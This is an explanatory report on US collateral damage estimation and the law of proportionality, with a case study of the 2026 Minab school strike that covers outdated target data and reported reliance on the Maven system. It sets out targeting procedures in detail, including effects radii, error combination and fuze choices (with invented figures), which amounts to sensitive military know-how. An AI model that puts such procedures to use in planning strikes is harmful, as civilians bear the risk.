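# Collateral Damage Estimation and Human Judgment of Proportionality

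## The proportionality rule and the estimate that informs it

Collateral damage estimation forecasts the harm a military strike may do to civilians and civilian property. US forces follow a standard procedure with up to five successive analyses, called Level 1 to Level 5. Analysts mainly check in the first four whether civilians or civilian property are close enough to the target to be at risk, then estimate the number of casualties in the fifth. The law of war forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. The forecast informs the commander, who must decide whether a strike would violate this rule.

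A training example in the Joint Staff's *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009), a briefing from the staff that serves the most senior US officers, shows how the estimate informs a proportionality judgment. The target is a bridge near a soccer stadium, a restaurant and a garage, and rings on the drawing mark how far the weapon's effects reach. The analyst works out how much of each place is affected, how many people are likely to be there, and what share of them to count as casualties. The slide gives no total, so suppose it is eight, and that no smaller weapon would bring the bridge down. The commander must then weigh eight expected casualties against the military value of destroying the bridge, with no formula for comparing them. The estimate stays the same whether the enemy's only supply road crosses that bridge, in which case the strike may be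 worth a great deal, or there are three other crossings within a mile, in which case it may be worth very little.

### What the rule forbids

The usual statement of the rule comes from Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on protecting victims of international armed conflicts. Article 51(5)(b) treats an attack as indiscriminate if it is likely to cause civilian death, injury or damage that would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Under Article 57, those who plan or decide on an attack must not launch one that would break this rule, and forces must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that it would do so.

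Article 57 also requires attackers to take all feasible precautions, when choosing weapons and methods, to avoid or at least minimize civilian harm. This duty applies even when the harm would not be excessive. A strike that will probably kill two civilians may pass the proportionality test and still be unlawful if the attacker could have used a smaller bomb that would have achieved the same military result without killing anyone.

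The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. The Defense Department's *Law of War Manual*, first issued in 2015 and last revised in 2023, states the rule in very similar words: combatants must refrain from attacks in which the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they expect to gain. Working documents for targeting staff are looser. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), the main public text of the estimation procedure, gives a short version that omits "concrete and direct". The Joint Staff briefing keeps those words, but in an instruction that commanders use the amount of force required to achieve such an advantage. That instruction concerns how much force a task needs, whereas the proportionality rule concerns whether the task is worth the civilian harm.

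Three expressions carry most of the weight.

The word "expected" makes the test a forecast, covering the harm that a reasonable person in the attacker's position would foresee, whatever the attacker hopes will happen.

The proportionality rule compares expected civilian harm with anticipated military advantage, so no casualty figure is excessive by itself. An attack expected to kill eight civilians may be lawful against one bridge but not against another that offers less military advantage. The *Law of War Manual* acknowledges that this comparison does not necessarily lend itself to empirical analysis, and lawyers still disagree about what "excessive" means in practice.

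The words "concrete and direct" limit which military advantages may be weighed against civilian harm. In its 1987 commentary on the protocol, the International Committee of the Red Cross interprets the phrase as requiring an advantage that is substantial and relatively close, and would disregard one that appears only in the long term. The *Manual* excludes hypothetical or speculative advantages but does not require the advantage to be immediate. This difference matters for the bridge if the attacker wants to destroy it because the enemy may begin an offensive next month.

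The test applies to what people could reasonably have known beforehand, because a rule meant to guide a decision can only use information that exists at the time. In their 2015 instruction, the Joint Chiefs of Staff likewise define feasible precautions by the information reasonably available at the time to those planning, authorizing or carrying out the attack. How the attack turned out therefore neither proves a violation nor excuses a reckless decision. But the word "reasonably" means a commander gains nothing by not looking for information. In its 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person would have expected, making reasonable use of the available information. Anyone reviewing a strike has to begin with the file as it stood at the moment of approval, then ask what missing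 information the staff could have obtained.

### Who answers for what

The analyst produces the estimate. Training takes five days, according to the Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026), and students must score at least 80 percent on both a practical and a written exam. Anyone who fails either exam repeats the whole course. The lesson on automated software comes after the exams and does not count toward qualification. Analysts are responsible for applying the method consistently and for telling the commander what they assumed. The Joint Chiefs of Staff expect them to confirm, before they start, that someone has determined that the thing to be attacked is the intended military target. Analysts are not responsible for that determination, which is called positive identification.

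Analysts get much of the data for the estimate from other groups. A joint technical group that studies munitions effects provides tables of how far each weapon's effects reach, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a government research center, provides tables of population density. If one of those tables is wrong for the place in question, an analyst can follow every step correctly and still produce a wrong estimate.

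The weaponeer chooses the weapon, the fuze and the method of delivery, and is responsible for whether the strike has the intended effect. This work can conflict with the analyst's, because each restriction that protects civilians, such as burying the warhead before it explodes, may weaken the strike or put the aircrew in more danger. The Joint Chiefs require analysts to work with weaponeers, or at least to account for their needs, so that measures to protect civilians do not defeat the mission.

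Lawyers are less prominent in these documents. In the 2009 briefing, the Joint Staff put "effects and legal review" into a single step in vetting a proposed target, and the question under that step is whether the strike would further the commander's objectives, which is not a legal question. In 2015, the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed the people with an inherent responsibility for precautions, from commanders through weapons operators to intelligence analysts, but left out lawyers. The lawyer's role is established elsewhere, for example in Article 82 of Additional Protocol I, which obliges states to make legal advisers available to commanders. An adviser can tell a commander that a strike would be unlawful, but the commander makes the decision and is responsible for it.

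The Joint Staff briefing states that commanders must conduct the proportionality analysis. It also describes how an estimate reached them in Afghanistan in 2009. A request passed through targeting cells at several headquarters, and analysts completed the estimate, with help from the intelligence agencies where they needed it. Staff then briefed the commander, who approved or refused the strike. By the time the commander saw the estimate, other people had settled most of what went into it.

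Two things complicate this division of labor. First, the duty to take precautions falls on everyone in the chain, including the crew that releases the weapon, so a pilot who sees a crowd arriving cannot rely on an estimate approved an hour earlier. Second, when a target may vanish within minutes, there may be no analyst available. Aircrew, forward observers or the controllers who direct air strikes from the ground then make what the Joint Chiefs of Staff call a field estimate, usually by voice. The Joint Chiefs describe this as a degraded mode that increases risk, and want at least one certified analyst in the approval chain.

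### The five questions

The Joint Chiefs reduce the whole method to five questions that someone must answer before a strike. In plain words, and in the 2015 version, they are these:

1. Has someone established that this is the intended military target?
2. Are there civilians, protected places, human shields who did not knowingly volunteer, or hazards such as a chemical plume within reach of the weapon?
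3. Could a different weapon, or a different way of using it, spare them and still accomplish the mission?
4. If not, how many civilian casualties do we think the attack will cause?
5. Would the harm be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage, and does a higher level of command have to take the decision?

Investigators can, at least in principle, check the answers to the first four questions. They can establish whether the building was a command post or a school and whether the restaurant was inside the blast. They can also count the dead, with difficulty, and compare the count with the forecast. They cannot settle the first half of the fifth question this way, because two commanders who agree on every fact about the bridge, the stadium and the eight expected casualties may still disagree about whether eight is too many.

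The first four questions also involve value choices, though. Whether a bystander is "within reach of the weapon" depends on a level of risk that someone chose before the analyst opened the table. Whether a weapon can "still accomplish the mission" depends on what the mission is. A small weapon may be enough if the commander needs a bridge closed for a week, but collapsing it into the river may require a large one. The wording of the objective can therefore change the answer to the third question, and with it the casualty figure in the fourth.

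The fifth question combines two tests that can have different results. One is the legal test, and the other depends on the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when and how forces may use force, and on thresholds that the president, the secretary of defense or a senior commander has fixed for the operation. Depending on how much the bridge matters, a forecast of eight casualties may be excessive even if it falls below the threshold for higher approval, or lawful even if it exceeds it. When a decision is sent to a higher authority, that authority must still judge whether the expected harm is excessive.

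Elsewhere in the 2015 text, the Joint Chiefs of Staff describe the need for an estimate as "separate and distinct from proportionality analysis" when discussing cyber operations and similar capabilities, which then had no joint estimation method. They also exempt some weapons from the method, including tank cannon, heavy machine guns and aircraft guns up to 105 millimeters, reasoning that the danger to civilians comes more from where the rounds land than from their explosive effect. Proportionality still governs those weapons, so a commander may have to judge proportionality without receiving an estimate.

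### Versions of the instruction

The rules have changed several times, so a reader assessing a particular strike needs the edition in force on that day. The first edition, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009), merged two documents from 2007, a manual on estimating damage and a policy on places that forces may not strike. The 2007 manual is easy to confuse with the 2015 instruction because both are numbered 3160.01B.

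Version A followed in October 2012 and version B in December 2015. For version B, the Joint Chiefs of Staff drew on operations in Iraq, Afghanistan and Libya and against the Islamic State. They removed a check on minimum target size from Level 2 and added a way to calculate what share of a large dual-use facility (one with both military and civilian uses) a strike would affect. They also reworded the first of the five questions, which in 2009 had read "Can I PID the object I want to affect?" (PID means positive identification). In version B, the question is whether the object has already been identified, because the Joint Chiefs wanted to make clear that identification is not primarily the analyst's job.

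Version C dates from 2018. Defense Daily, a trade newspaper, describes it as classified and reports that US Central Command used it in the campaign against the Islamic State. The newspaper also reports that in 2018 US doctrine dropped the cut-off value, a preset number of expected civilian casualties above which a strike needed higher approval. Version D came out in 2021, and the Joint Targeting School's 2026 syllabus cites version E, dated 31 July 2024. The school still teaches five levels, ending in a casualty analysis, and still gives students tables of effects radii and a casualty worksheet. The basic structure of the 2015 method has evidently survived, but its individual thresholds and multipliers may have changed, so a figure from 2015 may not have governed a strike in 2025.

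### What the Joint Chiefs claim for the estimate

In the 2015 text, the Joint Chiefs of Staff describe the method as a balance of probability, statistical analysis and "operational art", and warn analysts and commanders not to treat its values as ground truth or an exact science. They add that estimates go out of date and that the real result may differ because of the surroundings, the reliability of the weapon or the quality of the intelligence. Whenever an estimate relies on measures to reduce harm, someone must tell the commander about the assumptions, errors and uncertainties that come with them. A reviewer can check whether this happened, since giving the commander only a number does not meet the requirement.

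According to the Joint Chiefs, the collateral damage estimate is one input to the decision. Others include the objectives of the operation, the law of war, the rules of engagement and the risk to friendly forces. They say any of these may outweigh the estimate, but that collateral damage may also be the overriding issue.

The Joint Chiefs write that the method should not serve as the sole justification to impede or delay fire on a legal military target. This is best read to mean that a high result, or an unfinished analysis, does not by itself forbid a strike. Someone must then look further or ask a higher authority, and if the commander concludes that the harm would be excessive, that conclusion stops the attack. The sentence cannot permit a strike regardless of the forecast, because an attack on a lawful target is still unlawful if the harm to people nearby would be excessive. The Joint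 Chiefs also state that nothing in the method limits or increases anyone's obligations under the law of war.

The Joint Chiefs give no matching warning against treating a low result as the sole reason to fire. They write that a low result means the method "supports engagement" of the target under the conditions attached to that level. Their general statement that the estimate is one input among several also covers low results, but a hurried staff could overlook it more easily than a specific warning.

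## Identifying the target and the civilians around it

In Level 1, the analyst confirms what the target is, marks its boundaries, and looks for civilians and protected places around it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call this the most important and complex step in the method, though it involves almost no arithmetic. All the later levels depend on its findings. The rules described here come from the 2015 instruction, version B.

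A low result at Level 1 ends the analysis and lets the commander use almost any conventional weapon in the US inventory. If the analyst mistakes an empty animal pen for a house, the result is high and someone has to do a Level 2 analysis. Overlooking a real house is much worse, because the analysis may end at Level 1 with almost no restriction on the weapon.

### The eight steps

| Step | Question | What the answer leads to |
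|---|---|---|
| 1. Positive identification | Has someone confirmed that this is the intended target? | If not, the process stops |
| 2. Target outline | Where does the target begin and end, and what is each part for? | The outline is the starting point for measuring distances |
| 3. Authorization | Is it a valid military target under the rules of engagement? | If not, the process stops |
| 4. Dual use | Does it also serve civilians, or do civilians run it? | If so, Level 5 casualty count |
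| 5. Hazard area | How far could the effects of a conventional weapon reach? | The analyst searches this area in step 6 |
| 6. Collateral objects and human shields | Are there protected people or places in the hazard area? | If so, high result; shields still at risk go into a Level 5 count |
| 7. Toxic plumes | Could the strike release chemical, biological or radioactive material? | If so, high result; Level 5 count if the target is the source or the analyst cannot spare a source nearby |
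| 8. Other health or environmental hazards | Could the strike cause widespread, long-term or severe harm? | Same as step 7 |

Positive identification can rest on visual recognition, electronic signals or, for a person, biometric data. It has to happen during target development and again before the attack, since a building may have new occupants by then.

For the second step, the analyst needs an image with the target outlined and a record of what each part of the site is for. The Joint Chiefs point out that military bases sometimes contain protected places. If someone outlines a whole base without separating out its clinic, the clinic becomes part of the target.

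Authorization means confirming that the target is permitted under the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's guidance. After that, an unfavorable answer to any later question leads to more analysis but does not stop the process.

At this step, a military facility also counts as dual-use if civilians staff or operate it. The bridge in the earlier example would be dual-use if both farmers and army trucks used it. Every dual-use target needs a casualty count, even if nothing else is within a mile, because civilians may be at the target itself. The commander, not the analyst, is responsible for deciding the target's predominant function.

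The analyst then draws the hazard area, using a single effects radius large enough for nearly every conventional weapon. The analyst checks this area for collateral objects on the no-strike list and searches the imagery for any that the list is missing. Every building counts, however small, unless it is clearly uninhabitable, for example because it has no roof.

Toxic plumes are a risk at sites such as refineries, pesticide plants and paper mills. If the target itself is the hazard, the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency must model the plume, and the analyst adds the agency's casualty figure to the Level 5 total. If the hazard is a neighboring plant, the analyst first looks for a way to attack the target without hitting the plant. The modeling and casualty count are required only if there is none. Even when the analyst can spare the plant, the commander must still be warned of the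 risk of hitting it by mistake.

The same rules apply to floods, uncontrollable fires and contamination, except that military medical intelligence staff or the Naval Oceanographic Office do the analysis. If any of these hazards is present, the decision may go to a higher authority, even if the estimated collateral damage is low.

### The no-strike list

Staff at a US regional command begin a no-strike list by searching a database. In 2015, the main US military intelligence database gave each facility a code for its function, such as 43410 for hospitals or 49610 for primary and secondary schools, and staff retrieved every record whose code marked a protected type of facility. The Joint Chiefs call the result a rudimentary list, to which staff add places that military units, government agencies and coalition partners nominate. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which oversees these records, checks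 them for wrong coordinates, duplicate identification numbers and wrong codes. The regional commander approves the list, and staff must check each target against the latest version before an attack.

Protected places fall into two categories. Category I, the more sensitive, includes hospitals, schools, places of worship, embassies, refugee camps and dams. Category II includes homes, markets, power stations, and the stadium and restaurant from the bridge example. Because nobody can survey a whole country at once, the Joint Chiefs tell staff to use any existing target list to decide where to look for protected places first. Places near a long-standing target should therefore be among the first that staff examine.

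A coordinate error can cause an analyst to miss a building that is on the list. Suppose the effects radius is 200 meters and a school is 180 meters from the target, but the database puts it at 220. The analyst finds nothing in the hazard area and reports a low result. At higher levels, analysts use the same coordinates to decide whether a smaller bomb would spare the school and how much of the building to count as affected. The Joint Chiefs want staff to locate protected places as accurately as targets, and warn that coordinates from some coarser imagery are not accurate enough for automated tools.

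An outdated record of a building's function can do more damage. If the database still lists a school as a warehouse, the query for protected places will miss it. An analyst who notices the building in an image but trusts its function code may then use a warehouse's population density at Level 5. If the code classifies the building as a purely military target, the estimate leaves out the people inside, because the method counts only civilians in dual-use targets or near a target.

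The Joint Chiefs give detailed instructions for a protected place that becomes a military target. Staff add a second code to its record and take it off the no-strike list. They should then review the intelligence periodically. If the place shows no sign of returning to its original use within 12 months, the command should have the protected entry removed from the database. There is no matching procedure for a military building that becomes civilian, so someone has to notice the change and nominate the building as a new entry.

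### What analysts assume when they do not know

The method counts everyone in a dual-use facility as a civilian unless intelligence supports a more specific description. Suppose a telephone exchange serves both the army and the town, and 40 people work there. Without further information, the analyst counts all 40 as civilians. If reliable intelligence shows that 12 are soldiers, the figure falls to 28. This default favors caution, but it applies only after someone has recognized the facility as dual-use.

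Unless someone confirms otherwise, staff must also assume that a protected place on a military base, such as a school or clinic, is still serving its protected purpose. They have to record it separately from the base and treat it as a collateral object unless they confirm that it supports a military objective.

The Joint Chiefs treat human shields who deliberately place themselves in the way of an attack as participants in the fighting, so analysts leave them out of the casualty count. People whom the enemy has forced or tricked into being there keep their protection. If analysts don't know whether someone is there voluntarily, they must treat that person as protected.

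Analysts can use pattern of life, meaning observations of when and where people are usually present, to help judge whether civilians are at a target by choice. But drone video of a crowd that gathers on a bridge every evening may not show whether soldiers ordered the people to go. The default assumption therefore matters a great deal, and setting it means deciding which mistake is worse. Counting volunteers as protected may make a strike harder to approve, while counting coerced people as volunteers leaves their deaths out of the estimate.

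The third default concerns old imagery. Commands should make sure the imagery behind an estimate is no more than 90 days old. The joint force commander, who leads the operation, or a formally designated representative may extend this to 180 days if intelligence shows no sign of changes to collateral objects in the area. This condition can be met simply because nobody has looked for changes. An analyst who has no imagery less than 90 days old may still complete the estimate, but must tell the commander about the added risk.

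The Joint Chiefs add in a footnote that the 90- and 180-day limits do not set a schedule for updating intelligence databases. A command can therefore have a week-old photograph of a building and a ten-year-old description of it, and the photograph is a safeguard only if someone compares the two.

### Formal and field estimates

Certified analysts prepare a formal estimate in an operations center, usually with access to imagery, databases and weaponeers. A field estimate is a degraded mode, but the Joint Chiefs still want people to use the standard concepts and tables and to document the result for later review. People making a field estimate are not usually authorized to carry out Level 4, which requires judging how well nearby buildings would withstand a blast.

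Forces may also skip some procedures for changing a protected place's status when time is short. Normally, the regional command must move the place from the no-strike list to a target list before anyone can approve a strike. Forces may attack without this step if they are taking fire from the building, or if intelligence confirms military use and the strike cannot wait. The type of estimate affects which omissions a reviewer can excuse, because a planning staff working from a list it has kept for years can order new imagery, while a pilot with three minutes to decide cannot.

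### The strike on the school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, at least one US Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian harm, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children, and at least 95 wounded. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* gives a higher death toll from Iranian state media of 168 children and 14 teachers. Frankel (2026), in *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago*, calls the strike the deadliest reported in the war.

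The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late October, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Most of what is public about the inquiry's findings comes from officials who spoke to reporters. Airwars notes that, as of June, the United States had not officially admitted causing the deaths, but had said the attack "correlated" with US strikes on a base of the Revolutionary Guard, part of Iran's armed forces.

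Livingstone (2026) reports in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* that the school was less than 100 yards from that base and had once been part of it. An Associated Press report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes a union representative who said the school belonged to a group of schools for children from families with close ties to the Guard or other state institutions. She added that the children were civilians whatever their family background.

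#### What the target data said

The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* (2026) reported in March that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. People briefed on the findings said US Central Command, the headquarters running the war, received Defense Intelligence Agency "target coding" that labeled the school building as a military target. Officers there used the outdated data to create coordinates for the strike, according to Human Rights Watch's (2026) summary of the report.

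The label was many years out of date. Satellite images reviewed by The New York Times show that a fence went up between the building and the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers near the building disappeared, three public entrances opened, a sports field was painted on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. By the day of the strike, the building had been separate from the base for at least nine years. It is less clear when the record was last revised. In March, investigators did not yet know whether the agency had updated its data or how the old version had reached Central Command.

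People familiar with the operation gave a competing explanation, according to Newser's summary of a Washington Post report. They said that the building was categorized as a "factory" and that planners may have confused it with a nearby arms depot. That would mean planners chose the wrong building, whereas the Times described an old label on the right coordinates.

Later reports support the explanation based on old data. Bloomberg reported on the inquiry in September, and the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) carried an account in *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026). Officials told Bloomberg that commercial images from 2018 already showed the colored walls and a soccer field. A US intelligence analyst noticed and recorded the changes in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. The Decoder, summarizing a Los Angeles Times report, also names the missed note and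 the unconnected systems as the two central failures.

The physical evidence also suggests that the mistake was in the data. NPR's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more buildings than earlier reported* (2026) found signs that the missiles hit the school as part of a precision attack on the neighboring complex. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* identified at least seven explosions along a line of about 325 meters. This pattern fits planned aimpoints better than a single stray missile.

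#### Which check should have caught it

Version E of the instruction, dated 2024, was probably in force by then, but its text is not public. The 2015 rules can still show where in the method the error could have been found.

The best chance to check the label came at the start of Level 1, when staff had to reconfirm the target's identity before the attack and establish what each building within the outline was for. Even with a waiver, their imagery could be no more than 180 days old. Images that recent would have shown a school with a sports field, separated from the base by a fence. Anyone who compared them with the label should have questioned the label.

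The search for collateral objects was less likely to help, since analysts use it to look for civilians around a target, and the school itself was marked as a target in the data. The check against the no-strike list would have worked only if the school had its own entry there. If it had, the school would almost certainly have been inside the Level 1 hazard area for the base. The result would have been high, and staff would have had to look for ways to spare the school, such as attacking at night. The missiles arrived at around 10:45 on a Saturday morning, according to an Iranian governor cited in a Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

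If the record did describe the building as a factory, the dual-use step offered another chance to catch the error, because someone should have asked whether civilians worked there. But unless that question led to a closer look at the building, the analyst would have counted factory workers instead of schoolchildren.

The error is hard to explain by lack of time. In Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, former military leaders said that the base would have been a deliberate target, one that staff select in advance, probably from a list compiled over decades. They said that human reviewers would have rechecked the targets in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. But they were describing normal practice, which does not establish that anyone reviewed this target. The large number of targets on the first day may also have left reviewers little time for each.

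Reports of earlier warnings make the failure look more serious. Three sources told CNN that repeated warnings to re-verify outdated target intelligence went unheeded, according to The New Arab. If they are right, the command knew about the general problem, even if nobody there had seen the 2019 note about this building. A CNN report in Egypt Independent says the failures went back years and that investigators had given their findings to Central Command by April.

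Human Rights Watch argues that the reported findings show a violation of the laws of war because US forces did not take all feasible precautions, even if they never meant to hit a school. Just Security, a law and policy site, also points to officers' reported failure to check the old data against current imagery or intelligence. This criticism is stronger than saying the casualty forecast was wrong, because the information was available from commercial satellites and the school's own website, and the attackers had a duty to make reasonable use of what they could obtain.

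#### What is known about AI's part

Officials involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on the Maven Smart System, Palantir's battlefield intelligence platform. 凤凰网 reported that staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information in the underlying intelligence, but a Palantir spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

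Whether AI selected the school is less certain. EconoTimes says Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the site as a target. The Decoder says Anthropic's Claude model, which was part of Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but that figure does not show whether the school was one of them. Semafor's sources blame humans and say the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, not fixed sites it has already identified. The Bloomberg and Semafor accounts can both be true, because software may recommend a building that people put on a target list years earlier.

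Some headlines overstate AI's role in the strike. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) lists outdated intelligence, old imagery and staffing cuts alongside overreliance on AI, so it does not support blaming AI alone. The outdated label is the best-supported cause, and it could have led to the same strike without AI.

David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. This was his opinion, not a finding of the inquiry. If he is right, the person who approved the strike may have seen only a file that described the school as a military target.

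## Effects radii and changes to the attack that reduce harm

If the target is the right one but the Level 1 hazard area contains civilians or protected places, the analyst goes on to Levels 2, 3 and 4. The analyst is looking for a weapon, and a way of using it, that would accomplish the mission while keeping the risk to those people and places below a set limit. At each level, the analyst looks up a distance in a table and compares it with a distance on the ground. Unless another date is given, the rules here come from the 2015 instruction, version B.

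### What goes into an effects radius

An effects radius is the distance from a detonation within which the risk to people or buildings exceeds a set threshold. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, it combines the reach of the warhead's most dangerous effect with an allowance for error, since the weapon may not explode exactly where planners intend.

The allowance covers two kinds of error. Delivery error is how far weapons tend to land from the aimpoint, and depends on the guidance system or the aircraft. Location error is how far the target's recorded coordinates may be from its true position. The tables use 90 percent figures for both, so a delivery error of 6 meters means that 90 percent of weapons should land within 6 meters of the aimpoint. A location error of 8 meters means there is a 90 percent chance that the target is within 8 meters of its recorded coordinates.

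The total error is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors:

√(6² + 8²) = √100 = 10 meters

Adding the two errors gives 14 meters, but the weapon would be that far off only if both errors were large and in the same direction. This seldom happens when the errors are unrelated, so 10 meters is more realistic. That is still a 90 percent figure, so about one weapon in ten should land farther off.

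The European External Action Service's *Avoiding and Minimizing Collateral Damage in EU-led Military Operations Concept* (2016) adapts NATO's method for EU operations and has a more cautious rule. Planners replace the target point with a circle whose radius is the location error, and measure from its edge. With the same figures, this adds the full 8 meters of location error to the 6 meters of delivery error.

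The specialists who produce the US tables then combine the total error with the reach of the warhead. If they add the two, a bomb with a total error of 10 meters and fragments that are dangerous out to 90 meters has an effects radius of 100 meters. Rounding up makes the radius larger, as does using the least accurate guidance system available for each guided warhead. For cluster weapons, the specialists also allow for the widest expected scatter of the bomblets.

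Terrain can also make the published radius too small. The tables mostly represent rolling terrain with soft soil, and the Joint Chiefs warn that the true radius on flat, open ground can be significantly larger. An analyst who uses the standard figure for a target on a desert plain may therefore underestimate the danger, even after the rounding up.

The analyst forms the hazard area by measuring the radius from the aimpoint or from the target's outline. Moving targets are harder because nobody knows exactly where a truck, for example, will be when the weapon arrives. The Joint Chiefs let analysts instead draw circles of that radius around the houses and schools along the truck's likely route. If they are reasonably confident that the truck will be outside every circle at the moment of impact, the collateral damage estimate is low.

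### What the thresholds measure

In Levels 1 to 3, the radius is the distance beyond which an unprotected person has less than a 10 percent chance of being seriously wounded. The tables are based on a person standing on open, rolling ground in a summer-weight uniform. A serious wound is one that needs treatment at a medical facility.

The Joint Chiefs word the Level 4 threshold for blast damage to nearby civilian buildings in two ways. In one passage, it is less than 1 percent fractional structural damage, which concerns how much of a building is damaged. In others, it is a 1 percent probability of fractional damage, which concerns how likely damage is. Anyone reviewing a Level 4 result would need to know which meaning the tables used.

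The 10 percent figure applies to one person at one spot, and neither threshold is the overall chance that a strike will harm someone. Suppose 20 people are standing just outside the radius, and each has an independent 9 percent chance of a serious wound. The chance that at least one of them will be seriously wounded is 1 − 0.91²⁰, or about 85 percent. The true figure would usually be lower, because the radius already allows for a large miss and few weapons miss that far toward the crowd. But the collateral damage estimate would be low whether one person or 20 were standing there.

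More explosions also add risk without changing the result. If a target has three aimpoints rated Level 2 low, Level 3 low and Level 4 low, the Joint Chiefs rate the whole target Level 4 low, the highest of the three. They do not add up the danger to a house that is close to all three aimpoints. Under the European External Action Service rules, several weapons aimed at the same point generally count as one.

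The thresholds also assume that the weapon is aimed at the right place. In a footnote, the Joint Chiefs write that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentifying the target, an error that no effects radius allows for.

Each threshold reflects a choice about how much risk to accept, which the French armed forces make separately for each theater of operations. Under *Collateral Damage Estimation* (2014), from their joint doctrine center, CICDE, the defense staff might set the risk to civilians at 0.1, 1 or 10 percent. Planners then keep it constant from Level 1 to Level 4 by adding restrictions on the weapon. The Joint Chiefs instead describe the risk as rising, from lowest after a low result at Level 1 to very low at Level 2 and slightly elevated for a guided weapon at Level 4. A commander who hears only that the result is "low" therefore doesn't know which of these risks applies.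 The Joint Chiefs also exclude live-fire training from the method, because the method accepts more risk than they would allow in training.

### Levels 2, 3 and 4 in one example

Suppose the target is a small building where an enemy unit stores rockets. No civilians use it, and it contains nothing toxic. The nearest house is 70 meters from the aimpoint. The radii in this table are invented, since the real tables are on a classified network.

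| Level | Invented radius | Result for a house at 70 m | What a low result would allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 m | High | Almost any conventional weapon |
| 2 | 200 m | High | Almost any guided weapon of the chosen type |
| 3, surface or air burst | 100 m | High | The chosen guided warhead, or one with a smaller radius |
| 3, delay fuze | 80 m | High | The same, with a delay fuze |
| 4 | 40 m | Low | The same, exploding underground or inside the target |

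The test is the same each time. If the radius is no greater than the distance to the nearest collateral object, the result is low and the analysis can stop. Otherwise, the result is high and the analyst continues.

Level 2 is only for guided weapons. Its table has two radii, one for weapons with a single warhead and one for cluster weapons, and each is the largest radius for its type in the Level 3 table. The analyst can measure from the target's outline, which is useful before anyone has chosen aimpoints. If that gives a high result, measuring from each aimpoint may still give a low one. A low result leaves the commander free to choose among the guided weapons.

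Planners go straight to Level 3 for unguided bombs and artillery. They used to first compare the target's shortest side with the size of the area in which 90 percent of such weapons would land. The Joint Chiefs later dropped this minimum-size check, but the European External Action Service kept a similar one in 2016.

At Level 3, the analyst considers a particular warhead and fuze. If the bomb explodes on the surface or in the air, the main danger is fragments, and the radius in this invented example is 100 meters. With a delay fuze, the bomb explodes after it has buried itself or entered the target, so the soil or walls absorb most of the fragments. The main danger is then debris, and the radius falls to 80 meters. This smaller radius applies only if the warhead is completely underground or inside a building with thick walls and few openings.

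For unguided bombs, the Level 3 radius also depends on the aircraft, and there is no reduced radius for a delay fuze. For artillery, the radius depends on the gun, the shell, the fuze, the range and how the crew aims. If a guided bomb has to explode on the surface to have the desired effect, the analyst usually skips Level 4 and goes directly to a casualty estimate.

At Level 4, the analyst looks at how well nearby buildings would withstand blast. The warhead must normally explode underground or inside the target, and cluster weapons are not allowed. The Joint Chiefs strongly discourage unguided bombs and artillery at this level. In the example, the radius falls to 40 meters, so the house at 70 meters is outside it and the result is low. The hazard area around the aimpoint is less than 1 percent of its size at Level 1.

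A low result is valid only under the conditions that produced it. If the crew set the bomb to explode on the surface, the 100-meter radius would apply again, and the house would be well inside it.

#### An outdoor market nearby

If there is also an occupied outdoor market 75 meters from the aimpoint, it is inside the 80-meter radius for a delay fuze, and people there have no walls to protect them. The 40-meter radius does not apply to the market because it measures blast damage to buildings. The analyst must therefore do a Level 5 casualty estimate but still completes Level 4 for the house to help choose the weapon.

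If the market were 10 meters farther away, at 85 meters, a delay fuze would be enough to keep it outside the Level 3 hazard area. The final result would then be Level 4 low, and no one would have to estimate casualties.

Analysts treat tents and cemeteries as outdoor places, tents because canvas does not stop fragments. Canals whose water is above ground level have a special rule because they could flood the surroundings. If such a canal is in the outer half of the Level 4 radius, the result can still be low, but if it is in the inner half, analysts must do a Level 5 analysis and assess the environmental damage. This rule does not apply to bombs below the 500-pound class.

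#### Choosing which building to measure

Level 4 requires judgment as well as arithmetic, because the result can depend on which building the analyst considers. Suppose a concrete office is 45 meters from another target and a mud-brick house is 60 meters from it. The invented Level 4 radius is 40 meters for concrete and 65 meters for mud brick. An analyst who considers only the nearest building gets a low result, because the office is outside its 40-meter radius. An analyst who considers the weakest building gets a high result, because the house is inside its 65-meter radius.

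Analysts usually base their estimate on the nearest building, because buildings in one neighborhood tend to be similar. When the buildings differ greatly, the Joint Chiefs let analysts use the weakest one or assess each separately. They must choose the approach that best reflects the situation, apply it consistently, and explain their assumptions to the commander.

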